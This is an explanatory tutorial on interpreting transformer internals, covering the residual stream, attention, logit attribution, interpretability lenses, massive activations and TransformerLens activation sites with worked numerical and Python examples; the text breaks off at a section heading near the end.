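# How to read mechanistic interpretability results: the residual stream, activations, pooling and sparse autoencoder features

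## How a language model turns text into vectors

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of the steps between a model's inputs and outputs, and of how those steps relate to the model's behaviour. A behavioural test compares only the inputs and outputs, so it leaves those steps unknown.

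Researchers often report what they find in one dense sentence. Here is an invented example (nobody ran this experiment):

> At layer 17 resid_post of Gemma 3 4B, one feature of a 64k-wide sparse autoencoder, max-pooled over the email, separates complaints from other emails with an AUROC of 0.91.

Each phrase names a choice that the reader has to understand, because a different choice could have given a different number.

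- "Gemma 3 4B" is a language model from Google with roughly four billion weights.
- "Layer 17" is the eighteenth of its 34 processing blocks, since the count starts at 0.
- "resid_post" is the point just after a block, where software can copy out one vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text.
- A "sparse autoencoder" (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rebuilds each of those vectors from a few units out of a large dictionary. "64k-wide" gives the size of the dictionary, and "one feature" is one unit in it.
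- "Max-pooled over the email" means that the email's score is the highest value the feature had on any of its tokens.
- "AUROC 0.91" means that a random complaint scores above a random other email 91% of the time.

Only the finding about complaints is made up. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Gemma 3 models and describe them in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*. For the 4B model, they offer the widest range of dictionaries at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Google's download page for these SAEs, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, lists the four layers as 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, has pages for the layer 17 dictionary, which it labels 65k. In these labels, 65k presumably means 65,536 features (64 times 1,024).

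The invented result also combines two approaches that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Researchers can break a network into parts and then ask what each part does, or they can start from a human concept and look for parts that match it. Training an SAE follows the first approach, since it breaks the network's vectors into parts without using emails labelled as complaints. The AUROC comes from the second, in which researchers search those parts for one that matches a concept chosen beforehand.

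### Tokens and embeddings

Gemma 3 is a decoder-only transformer, a design that *The Life of a Token* (2026) calls the dominant backbone of modern language models. The original transformer also had a separate encoder to support translation, which many later language models dropped. The decoder's only task is to assign a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far.

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which each token has its own number. The vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 tokens, according to Gemma's documentation. Our example sentence is "My order arrived broken again", and we assume that each of its five words is one token. Rarer words often split into several tokens. Gemma also puts a special start token in front of the text, which the example ignores.

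That number picks out a row in a large table, the embedding matrix. Each row holds 2,560 numbers, a length called the model's d_model. The table has 262,144 rows, so it contains about 671 million numbers; the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 675 million embedding parameters. The lookup turns the sentence into five vectors of 2,560 numbers each.

These vectors don't yet reflect context. The token "order" has the same embedding in "my order arrived" as in "in order to". Some transformers add a second vector that encodes the token's position, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes it in the formula for the starting vector. Gemma 3 instead introduces position later, in the attention computation.

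### Arithmetic on vectors

Almost everything that a transformer, and later a researcher, does to these vectors uses a handful of operations. Two dimensions are enough to illustrate these operations, so let a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3).

Addition works entry by entry, so a + b = (7, 7). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and b also has length 5.

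The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so a · b = 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. It is large and positive when two long vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. If c = (4, −3), then a · c = 12 − 12 = 0, so a and c are at right angles.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. For a and b, it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles its dot product with b to 48, but the cosine stays at 0.96.

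McDougall and colleagues note that the lengths of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites in a model. A dot product of 40 may therefore be large at one layer and negligible at another, and comparing raw dot products across layers mostly means comparing vector lengths.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes the dot product of the vector with each column of the matrix. If the matrix has 10,240 columns, the result has 10,240 entries, one for each column. The multiplication therefore measures the vector along many directions at once.

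### What a block does

The five vectors now pass through 34 blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network). Each of these computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there. This running sum is the residual stream.

Attention is the only operation in a transformer that mixes positions, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe its basic action as moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in Gemma 3 4B. For one head, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a computation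 that comes down to two lines:

```
a(i, j)   = softmax over j ≤ i of  (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d_head
output(i) = sum over j ≤ i of  a(i, j) · x_j W_V W_O
```

x_i is the vector at position i, and the four W's are matrices learned in training. The first line scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of a "query" made from x_i and a "key" made from x_j. Both vectors have d_head entries, which is 256 in this model. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add to 1, and the second line uses these weights to take a weighted sum.

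Suppose that at "broken" one head has weight 0.6 on "order", 0.2 on "broken" itself and 0.1 on each of the other two words so far, and that the head's matrices turn "order" into (2, 0), "broken" into (0, 5) and the others into (0, 0). The head's output at "broken" is 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (1.2, 1.0). The block adds this output to the vector for "broken", which then carries some information about an order.

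W_Q and W_K determine where the head gets information, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues emphasize this separation because it lets researchers study the two questions independently.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 10,240 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 2,560 numbers. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the values just after the nonlinear function, so by their definition the 2,560 entries of a residual stream vector are not neurons. Other papers use the word more loosely, so it helps to check which numbers it refers to.

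Gemma's MLP has a third matrix that acts as a gate. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists this matrix among the components of two other Gemma 3 models. Each of the 34 blocks has three MLP matrices of 2,560 × 10,240, so the MLPs hold about 2.7 billion of the 3.2 billion weights outside the embedding. The formulas above leave out normalisation, a step in which Gemma 3 rescales vectors before and after each sublayer.

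### Causal masking

In both lines of the attention formula, j never exceeds i. This restriction, called the causal mask, sets the weight on every later position to zero. During training the model has to predict the next token at every position, and without the mask it could attend to the position that already contains that token.

A token's vectors therefore depend on that token and the ones before it, and on nothing after. Compare the word "charge" in four openings:

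- "The charge on my card is wrong"
- "The charge on my phone is low"
- "My card shows a charge"
- "My phone lost its charge"

In the last two, different words come before "charge", so its vectors differ from the first block onwards, although its embedding is the same. In the first two, only "The" comes before it, so its vectors are identical at every layer, apart from rounding, even though a human reader understands the word differently in each. The words that settle the meaning come later, so only the vectors of later tokens, such as "card" or "phone", can reflect it.

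In the invented study, too, if an email opens with "Dear team" and the complaint starts in the third sentence, the feature values on the greeting can't depend on the complaint. Anyone who wants a single score per email therefore has to choose which tokens count. The invented study used the highest feature value among an email's tokens.

In 29 of Gemma 3's 34 blocks, attention reaches back only within a window of 1,024 tokens. The other five (blocks 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29) reach back over the whole text. This makes no difference for a short email. In a long one, information from far back can still reach a windowed block indirectly, through the tokens in between. Ji explains that Gemma 3 uses bidirectional attention for image inputs, so every piece of an image can draw on every other. Some text models, such as BERT, use bidirectional attention throughout, so the restriction to earlier tokens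 does not apply to them.

### From the last vector to the next token

After block 33, the model multiplies the vector at each position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. This produces one number per token, called a logit. Each logit is the dot product of the final vector and that token's column, so a token gets a high logit when the two point in similar directions.

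Logits are raw scores and can have any size or sign. Softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

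The model makes such a prediction at every position. At "order", it predicts the token that follows "My order", and at "again", the token that follows the whole sentence. To write text, the software picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it and repeats the process.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no blocks, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding. It can use only the current token to predict the next one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". To use earlier tokens as well, a model needs the attention layers in its blocks.

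### Weights, activations and array shapes

The matrices in this account are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every email. The vectors, attention scores and logits are activations, which the model computes for each input and which are lost after the run unless somebody saves them. Sharkey and colleagues describe the learned parameters as carrying out the steps of an algorithm, and the activations as what those steps transform. Papers use several words for activations. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably.

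Further training changes a model's weights, and therefore its activations for the same text. Google released Gemma 3 4B in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version for chat, and McDougall and colleagues supply separate SAEs for each. The invented result is incomplete because "Gemma 3 4B" alone does not identify which version produced the vectors.

Software stores the activations from one site as an array with the shape `[batch, position, d_model]`, where `batch` is the number of texts in the run, `position` indexes the tokens in each text, and `d_model` is the vector length. The example sentence gives an array of 1 × 5 × 2,560. A batch of 32 emails, each padded to 200 tokens, gives 32 × 200 × 2,560, or about 16.4 million numbers. Saving the output of all 34 blocks for these emails would take about 557 million numbers, or 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes each. Studies of many thousands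 of texts therefore have reason to save only a few layers or only some of the tokens.

For example, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) ran prompts like "The month of the year is January" through Gemma 2 2B, an earlier model whose vectors have 2,304 entries. It read resid_post at all 26 layers and kept only the vector at the last token. Because of causal masking, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole prompt. For the twelve months, this selection leaves a 12 × 2,304 array at each layer, with no position axis.

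Papers also differ in whether they write vectors as rows or columns, which can confuse newcomers. Ferrando and colleagues use rows and write xW, while Elhage and colleagues use columns and write Wx. The computation is the same, but the matrix is transposed, meaning its rows become columns. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) warn in their course notes *Formulation* that the row convention confuses mathematicians.

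## The residual stream: the running sum that every layer reads and adds to

An array saved at resid_post contains residual stream vectors, and interpreting one requires some idea of how the model builds it. Each block updates the stream twice:

```
x_mid  = x_pre + attention(norm(x_pre))
x_post = x_mid + MLP(norm(x_mid))
```

Here x_pre is a token's vector as it enters the block, x_mid is the vector after attention, and x_post is the vector as it leaves. The x_post of one block is the x_pre of the next. Attention also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, which the first equation omits.

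The function norm rescales its input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes RMSNorm, the version in the Llama models, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies the result by √d_model. RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, but these weights can be folded into the next matrix. With the weights folded in, every vector that enters a sublayer has the same length.

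Normalisation rescales only the sublayer's input, so the x_pre that the equation carries forward keeps its original length. This arrangement is called pre-norm. Gemma 3 also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream.

In this example, a model with two blocks and a d_model of 4 processes "My order arrived", and we follow its vector for "arrived". The sublayer outputs are invented.

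| Source | Vector added | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| Block 0 attention | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0) |
| Block 0 MLP | (0, 0, −1, 3) | (1, 1, 1, 3) |
| Block 1 attention | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
| Block 1 MLP | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 3) |

The final vector is the sum of the five vectors in the middle column. In Gemma 3 4B, the final vector is the sum of 69 vectors, one embedding and 68 sublayer outputs. The vector at layer 17 resid_post is the sum of the first 37.

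The first entry of the final vector is 2, with 1 coming from the embedding and 1 from block 1's attention. A researcher can't work out these contributions from the sum alone, so they have to save the sublayer outputs as well as the stream.

### Direct logit attribution

A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with the token's unembedding column. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too, with one term for the embedding and one for each sublayer. Loftus and colleagues describe this as moving the unembedding matrix inside the sum. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution.

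Suppose that the column for "broken" is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the column for "late" is (0, 0, 1, 0). Leaving the final normalisation aside for now, the contributions are:

| Source | "broken" | "late" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Block 0 attention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block 0 MLP | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Block 1 attention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block 1 MLP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 3 |

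The block 0 MLP accounts for all of the model's preference for "broken" over "late". The embedding contributes just as much in the "broken" column, but it raises "late" by the same amount, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An attribution for a single logit can therefore mislead, so readers should check whether a paper reports one logit or a difference between two.

The method also counts only the direct path from a sublayer's output to the unembedding. Block 0's attention contributes 0 in the table, but it may still play an important role. Block 0's MLP received a vector that included the attention output, and may have produced (0, 0, −1, 3) because of it. If so, removing the attention output would also remove the MLP's contribution.

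The model applies RMSNorm once more before the unembedding. The vector (2, 0, 1, 3) has length √14, or about 3.74, so RMSNorm multiplies it by 2/3.74, or about 0.53. This reduces the logit for "broken" from 4 to 2.14, with the embedding and the block 0 MLP each contributing 1.07.

This factor depends on the whole vector. Suppose block 1's attention had added (5, 0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0, 0). The final vector would be (6, 0, 1, 3), the factor would be about 0.29, and the logit for "broken" would be 1.18. Block 1's attention has a direct contribution of 0 in both cases, but the larger addition nearly halves the logit by making the final vector longer.

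The usual workaround is to treat the factor from the actual run as a constant. This splits the logit exactly for that run, but it doesn't predict what the logit would have been if a sublayer's output had been different. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis, arguing that it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". In the example, the variable scaling is the change from 0.53 to 0.29.

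### The stream as a communication channel

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. A sublayer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by the sublayer's input matrices and "writes" to the stream by adding its output to it.

Different sublayers can use different subspaces of the stream. A subspace is the set of all vectors built from a few chosen directions. In the four-number example, the vectors of the form (p, q, 0, 0) make up a two-dimensional subspace. An attention head in Gemma 3 4B has 256 internal dimensions, so it can write only to a subspace with at most 256 of the stream's 2,560 dimensions. Two heads that write to separate subspaces don't interfere with each other, and a later head that reads from only one of those subspaces receives nothing from the other.

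*Talking Heads*, a study of how layers in two trained language models pass information to each other, found such channels. In GPT-2, a three-dimensional subspace helps mark the positions of items in a list. When this subspace has to represent many items, the model has trouble copying the right one. The researchers could predict some of the interactions between distant heads from the weight matrices alone, and their edits to the model often raised accuracy on a synthetic list task by more than 20%. These results support the metaphor more strongly than a correlation would, but they concern one mechanism in small models.

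Information stays in the stream until a later sublayer removes it. In the example, block 0's attention writes a 1 into the second entry and block 1's MLP cancels it, so anyone who reads the stream only after block 1 will miss it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components in real models also remove information. For example, some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect.

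"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests that some neurons and attention heads may clear information from the stream because space there is scarce. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the end of block 17 in Gemma 3 4B (counting from 0), 18 MLPs with a total of 184,320 neurons have written to a stream of 2,560 dimensions, a ratio of 72 to 1. Models may fit more information into the stream by storing it along more directions than there are dimensions. This idea, known as superposition, motivates sparse autoencoders.

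A single coordinate of the stream also need not have a meaning of its own. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24. A quarter turn changes them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), which changes every entry but leaves the dot product at 24. Similarly, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no "privileged basis". Nothing in the architecture suggests that entry 812, for example, should stand for a concept. Training can still single out particular coordinates, as the very large activations described below show.

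### Limits of the channel metaphor

The sublayers do all the computing, and the residual stream only adds up their outputs. If a complaint feature is active at layer 17 resid_post, block 17 or any earlier block could have written that information, which then stayed in the sum.

Information can also be in the stream without affecting the output. The first entry of the example's final vector is 2, but the columns for "broken" and "late" both have a zero there, so that entry affects neither logit except through the final scaling. Likewise, a direction could separate complaints from other emails almost perfectly even if the model never uses it when writing a reply.

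*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, argues that adding a vector to the stream won't necessarily have a predictable effect, though people often assume it will because the stream is a sum and they call it linear. Suppose a researcher adds (0, 0, 0, 1) to the example's stream after block 0. The final vector would be (2, 0, 1, 4) if block 1's outputs stayed the same. But those outputs may change, because both of block 1's sublayers now receive a different input, and normalisation and the MLP respond to it nonlinearly.

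According to the note, one can also write the layers of a network without residual connections as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the others, so additive structure in this sense can't justify a method. The note says that adding vectors often works in practice, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easier to learn, but that researchers should show this by experiment for each method. That seems right, and it doesn't undermine direct logit attribution, which divides up a single completed run without predicting what a changed run would do.

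### Similarity between neighbouring layers

If each block adds only a little to the stream, vectors at neighbouring layers should be similar. In the example, the stream is (1, 1, 1, 3) after block 0 and (2, 0, 1, 3) after block 1. The cosine similarity between these vectors is 12 / (√12 × √14), or about 0.93.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured this over 10 million tokens in six open Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The average cosine between adjacent layers rose with model size. Before comparing the vectors, they subtracted the average vector at each layer. This matters because a large component shared by all tokens pushes every cosine towards 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, but after adding (100, 0) to both, their cosine is above 0.99.

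They then trained one SAE on the vectors from all layers of a model, whereas researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active through the later ones. Over many tokens, individual features were active at several layers. For any one token, however, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. The variance in a feature's active layer was about 100 times greater across tokens than within a single token.

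Lawson and colleagues got much the same result when they first passed the vectors through learned transformations meant to align the layers. This suggests that the result doesn't arise just because the model stores the same information in different coordinates at each layer. The SAE may be part of the explanation. In their main setup it kept only the 32 strongest features of each vector, so a feature could drop out because others became stronger.

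The four-number example shows how both findings can be true. The cosine similarity between its two layers is 0.93, even though block 1 erased the second entry. Similar vectors at layers 16 and 17 therefore don't guarantee that a feature found at one layer will be active at the other.

### Growth of vector length

The residual stream vector also tends to get longer with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that its average length in GPT2-XL, which has 48 blocks, grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth, although the length fell in some. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), the length often grows by several orders of magnitude from the embeddings to the final layers.

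Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation is that normalisation makes it hard to delete information. In the example, block 1's MLP receives a normalised version of (2, 1, 1, 3) and outputs (0, −1, 0, 0), which deletes the second entry exactly. If the stream had been (4, 2, 2, 6), the normalised input would have been identical, so the MLP would have produced the same output and only reduced the second entry from 2 to 1. To delete reliably, a sublayer would have to recover the original length from its normalised input. Writing new information with longer vectors avoids the need to delete, since the old information then makes up a smaller share of the stream.

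They offer this as a hypothesis. They found that the attention weights in GPT2-XL increase with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that training built the growth into the weights but doesn't establish why.

An update of a given size matters less when the stream vector is longer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that with pre-norm, the next block's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) shows that the same update can turn a short vector substantially but a long one barely at all. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream vector turns it by 45 degrees if the stream vector has length 5, but by about 6 degrees if it has length 50. The same applies to a vector that a researcher adds, so an intervention of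 fixed size will usually have a weaker effect at a late layer, where the stream vector tends to be longer.

Some newer designs replace the plain running sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports on a pilot that used a weighted selection among earlier layers instead. The average largest value in the stream fell from 97.9 to 38.9. The two equations at the start of this section don't hold as written for these models.

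### Very large activations on the first token

Researchers often leave out the first position when they average over tokens, because its vectors are so different from those at other positions. Kolter, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a very few activations in language models can be up to 100,000 times larger than others, and named them massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in just two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, on the starting token and on the first full stop or line break.

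Sun and colleagues found that, in the same model, the MLP of block 1 adds these values to the stream. They persist through most of the network because the contributions of the blocks in between are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The MLP of block 30, one block before the last, then cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also reports that massive activations emerge at one layer and then travel through the residual connections.

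Whether a token develops massive activations depends more on its position than on which token it is. Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 99.65% of them developed massive activations. The causal mask helps to explain this, because it lets the first token attend only to itself. Each attention sublayer therefore applies the same fixed matrix to the first token's normalised vector, whatever the rest of the text contains. In the early blocks, this moves the vector towards a direction that the MLP amplifies enormously.

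This also fits Heimersheim and Turner's account of deletion. The stream at a fixed starting token is the same in every text, so its length is predictable, and a late block can learn to cancel exactly what an early block wrote.

A few such values can dominate a summary of many tokens. If one coordinate is 1,000 on the first token and 1 on each of the other 199, its mean is about 6 with the first token and 1 without it. A study's results can therefore depend heavily on whether it included the first token.

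The size of the effect depends on the model's design. Sun and colleagues trained several Llama-style models with seven billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation was 3,818 with ordinary pre-norm and 520 with an additional normalisation after each sublayer. The model with the additional normalisation also predicted text slightly better. Gemma 3 has this additional normalisation, so figures from Llama may not apply to it.

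### The logit lens and its successors

Because every block adds to the same stream, a researcher can apply the unembedding matrix at an intermediate layer, as though the model had stopped there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in 2020. In the four-number example, "broken" and "late" both score 2 at the embedding, then 4 and 1 after block 0. This suggests that block 0 settled the choice between them. Unlike direct logit attribution, which scores each sublayer's addition separately, the logit lens scores the total so far.

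The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at an intermediate layer as at the final layer, which is often false in early layers. To address this, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It learns a separate transformation for each layer, trained to make that layer's readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach. They ask what would happen to the final vectors if the stream at a given layer changed slightly. Such a change passes through the remaining blocks and affects the final vectors at that position and later ones. For a small change the effect is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. They averaged this matrix over positions and a thousand prompts to get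 one matrix J per layer. With the stream vector h written as a column, the two lenses are:

```
logit lens:     softmax( W_U norm(h) )
Jacobian lens:  softmax( W_U norm(J h) )
```

W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers. They diverge in earlier layers, where the Jacobian lens produces interpretable words at depths where the logit lens does not. Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens less useful than either for this purpose, because it tends to produce the model's final answer at earlier layers.

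Most of their experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" component of the stream for an "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These interventions are much better evidence than the readouts alone, although many of them failed.

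The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary one vector in the stream. In the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, roughly 25 of these vectors were active at a time. Together they explained at most 10% of the stream's variance.

That small share still had a large effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues split the stream's representations of concepts into the part that the lens vectors could express, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, then tried to change its choice to another item by swapping only one of the two parts, at equal strength. Swapping the lens part put the replacement among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The share of variance a component explains is therefore a poor guide to its effect on what the model writes.

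The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this noise could reflect a failure of the lens at those depths rather than a lack of content. Readers who want to try the method can follow *J-Space*, a walk-through on Hugging Face that reproduces a small example on an open model.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. They gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks using passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the task. Swapping the "Spanish" component for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. It must have drawn on some information about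 the language, but evidently not on the swapped component.

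## Choosing the layer and site where activations are read

The invented complaint result uses vectors from layer 17 resid_post. The researcher could have picked any of Gemma 3 4B's 34 blocks, and each block has several sites, the exact points where software can copy or change activations. Vectors from two sites often have the same length but different contents, so reading from the wrong site can give a wrong result without an error message.

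### The sites in a block

The usual site names come from TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for saving and editing a model's activations. Its reference page, *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, gives the shapes below. The only new size is d_mlp, the number of hidden units in the MLP, which is 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B.

| Site | Shape | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | [batch, position, d_model] | The stream as it enters the block | What information is available before this block? |
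| resid_mid | [batch, position, d_model] | The stream after attention | What information is available to the MLP? |
| resid_post | [batch, position, d_model] | The stream as it leaves the block | What information is available after this block? |
| attn_out | [batch, position, d_model] | The output of the attention sublayer | What did attention contribute here? |
| mlp_out | [batch, position, d_model] | The output of the MLP | What did the MLP contribute here? |
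| z | [batch, position, head, d_head] | Each head's weighted sum, before the output matrix W_O | What did each head gather from the tokens? |
| result | [batch, position, head, d_model] | Each head's output after W_O | What did each head contribute? |
| MLP pre and post | [batch, position, d_mlp] | The MLP's hidden units, before and after the nonlinear function | Which neurons were active? |

The three resid sites hold the accumulated state. All the others hold the work of one sublayer, or of a part of one.

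In block 1 of the earlier four-number example, attention adds (1, 0, 0, 0), the MLP adds (0, −1, 0, 0), and resid_post is (2, 0, 1, 3). Suppose the fourth entry records that something is broken. That entry is 3 in resid_post but 0 in both attn_out and mlp_out, because block 0 wrote the information. A classifier's good score on block 1's resid_post therefore doesn't show that block 1 computed the information.

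TransformerLens has one function for reading the accumulated residual stream and another for reading the separate contributions to it. The documentation demonstrates both on a tiny model with 8 blocks, using the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the", where the expected next token is "road". When the logit lens is applied to the accumulated stream before block 0, 4,442 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary score higher than "road". That number is down to 78 before block 6, rises to 387 before block 7 and ends at 6, so the prediction doesn't improve steadily.

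The example for separate contributions names block 3's attention as the most important component, apparently because of an indexing mistake. It scores ten components (two embeddings and eight attention outputs) at seven positions, giving 70 scores. The code finds the index of the highest score in the list of 70, then uses that index to look up a name in the list of ten components. Block 3's attention is at index 5 in the list of names, counting from 0, so the highest score must also be at index 5. In the list of 70, index 5 is the token embedding at position 5, which is probably the word "cross".

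### Heads and hidden units

An attention sublayer's output, attn_out, is the sum of its heads' results, plus a fixed bias vector if the model has one. Suppose a sublayer has no bias and two heads, which contribute (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0). Then attn_out is (0, 1, 0, 0), which doesn't show that the two heads nearly cancel. Per-head activations are therefore needed to support a claim about a particular head.

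The per-head results take up a lot of memory. In Gemma 3 4B they are 8 × 2,560 = 20,480 numbers per token in each block, compared with 8 × 256 = 2,048 for z. Researchers can save z instead and multiply by W_O later, since z and W_O fully determine the results.

In Gemma's gated MLP, a hidden unit's activation is ambiguous. The MLP computes two numbers for each unit, applies the nonlinear function to one of them (the gate) and multiplies the result by the other. In TransformerLens' class reference, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, "pre" is the gate before the nonlinear function and "post" is the final product. If the nonlinear function turns the gate into 1.5 and the other number is −2, "post" is −3, but the neuron's value would be 1.5 by Ferrando and colleagues' definition. A paper on neurons in a gated model should therefore state which number it used.

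### A short extraction

A hook is a function that the software runs when the model reaches a given site. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that the hook receives the activations and can save, change or replace them. The method `run_with_cache` saves activations from every available site during one run.

The code below reads block 5 of GPT-2, a small model with 12 blocks and a d_model of 768.

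```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("My order arrived broken again")

pre  = cache["blocks.5.hook_in"]          # resid_pre
attn = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_out"]    # attn_out
mid  = cache["blocks.5.ln2.hook_in"]      # resid_mid
mlp  = cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_out"]     # mlp_out
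post = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]         # resid_post
next_pre = cache["blocks.6.hook_in"]      # resid_pre of block 6

print(post.shape)
print((post - next_pre).norm() / post.norm())
print((mid - pre - attn).norm() / attn.norm())
print((post - mid - mlp).norm() / mlp.norm())
```

The shape should be 1 × 5 × 768, or 1 × 6 × 768 if the library adds a start token before the text. The difference matters because the first position often has the huge activations described earlier.

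The last three lines test identities that follow from how the stream works:

```
resid_post of block i  =  resid_pre of block i+1
resid_mid              =  resid_pre + attn_out
resid_post             =  resid_mid + mlp_out
```

Each printed ratio should be close to 0. Because of the first identity, one vector can have two names. For example, the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* describes `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` as the point between layers 6 and 7.

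The tests catch errors that checking the shapes would miss. If the array labelled `attn` actually contained resid_mid, its shape would be right, but the second ratio would be the length of resid_pre divided by the length of resid_mid. In the four-number example, that is √12 / √15, or about 0.89.

The identities hold in every block, so satisfying them doesn't show that the block number is right. You can check the numbering by comparing the resid_pre of block 0 with the embeddings. In GPT-2, it should equal the token embedding plus the position embedding.

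Rounding can also make a correct test appear to fail. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, numbers between 512 and 1,024 are rounded to the nearest multiple of 4. When a stream has very large activations, this rounding can cause visible errors in the identities, so it is best to run the tests in four-byte precision.

Once you have chosen a site, you can save its activations alone. For example, passing `names_filter="blocks.5.hook_out"` to `run_with_cache` keeps only resid_post at block 5. The invented study would use `blocks.17.hook_out`.

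### Old and new hook names

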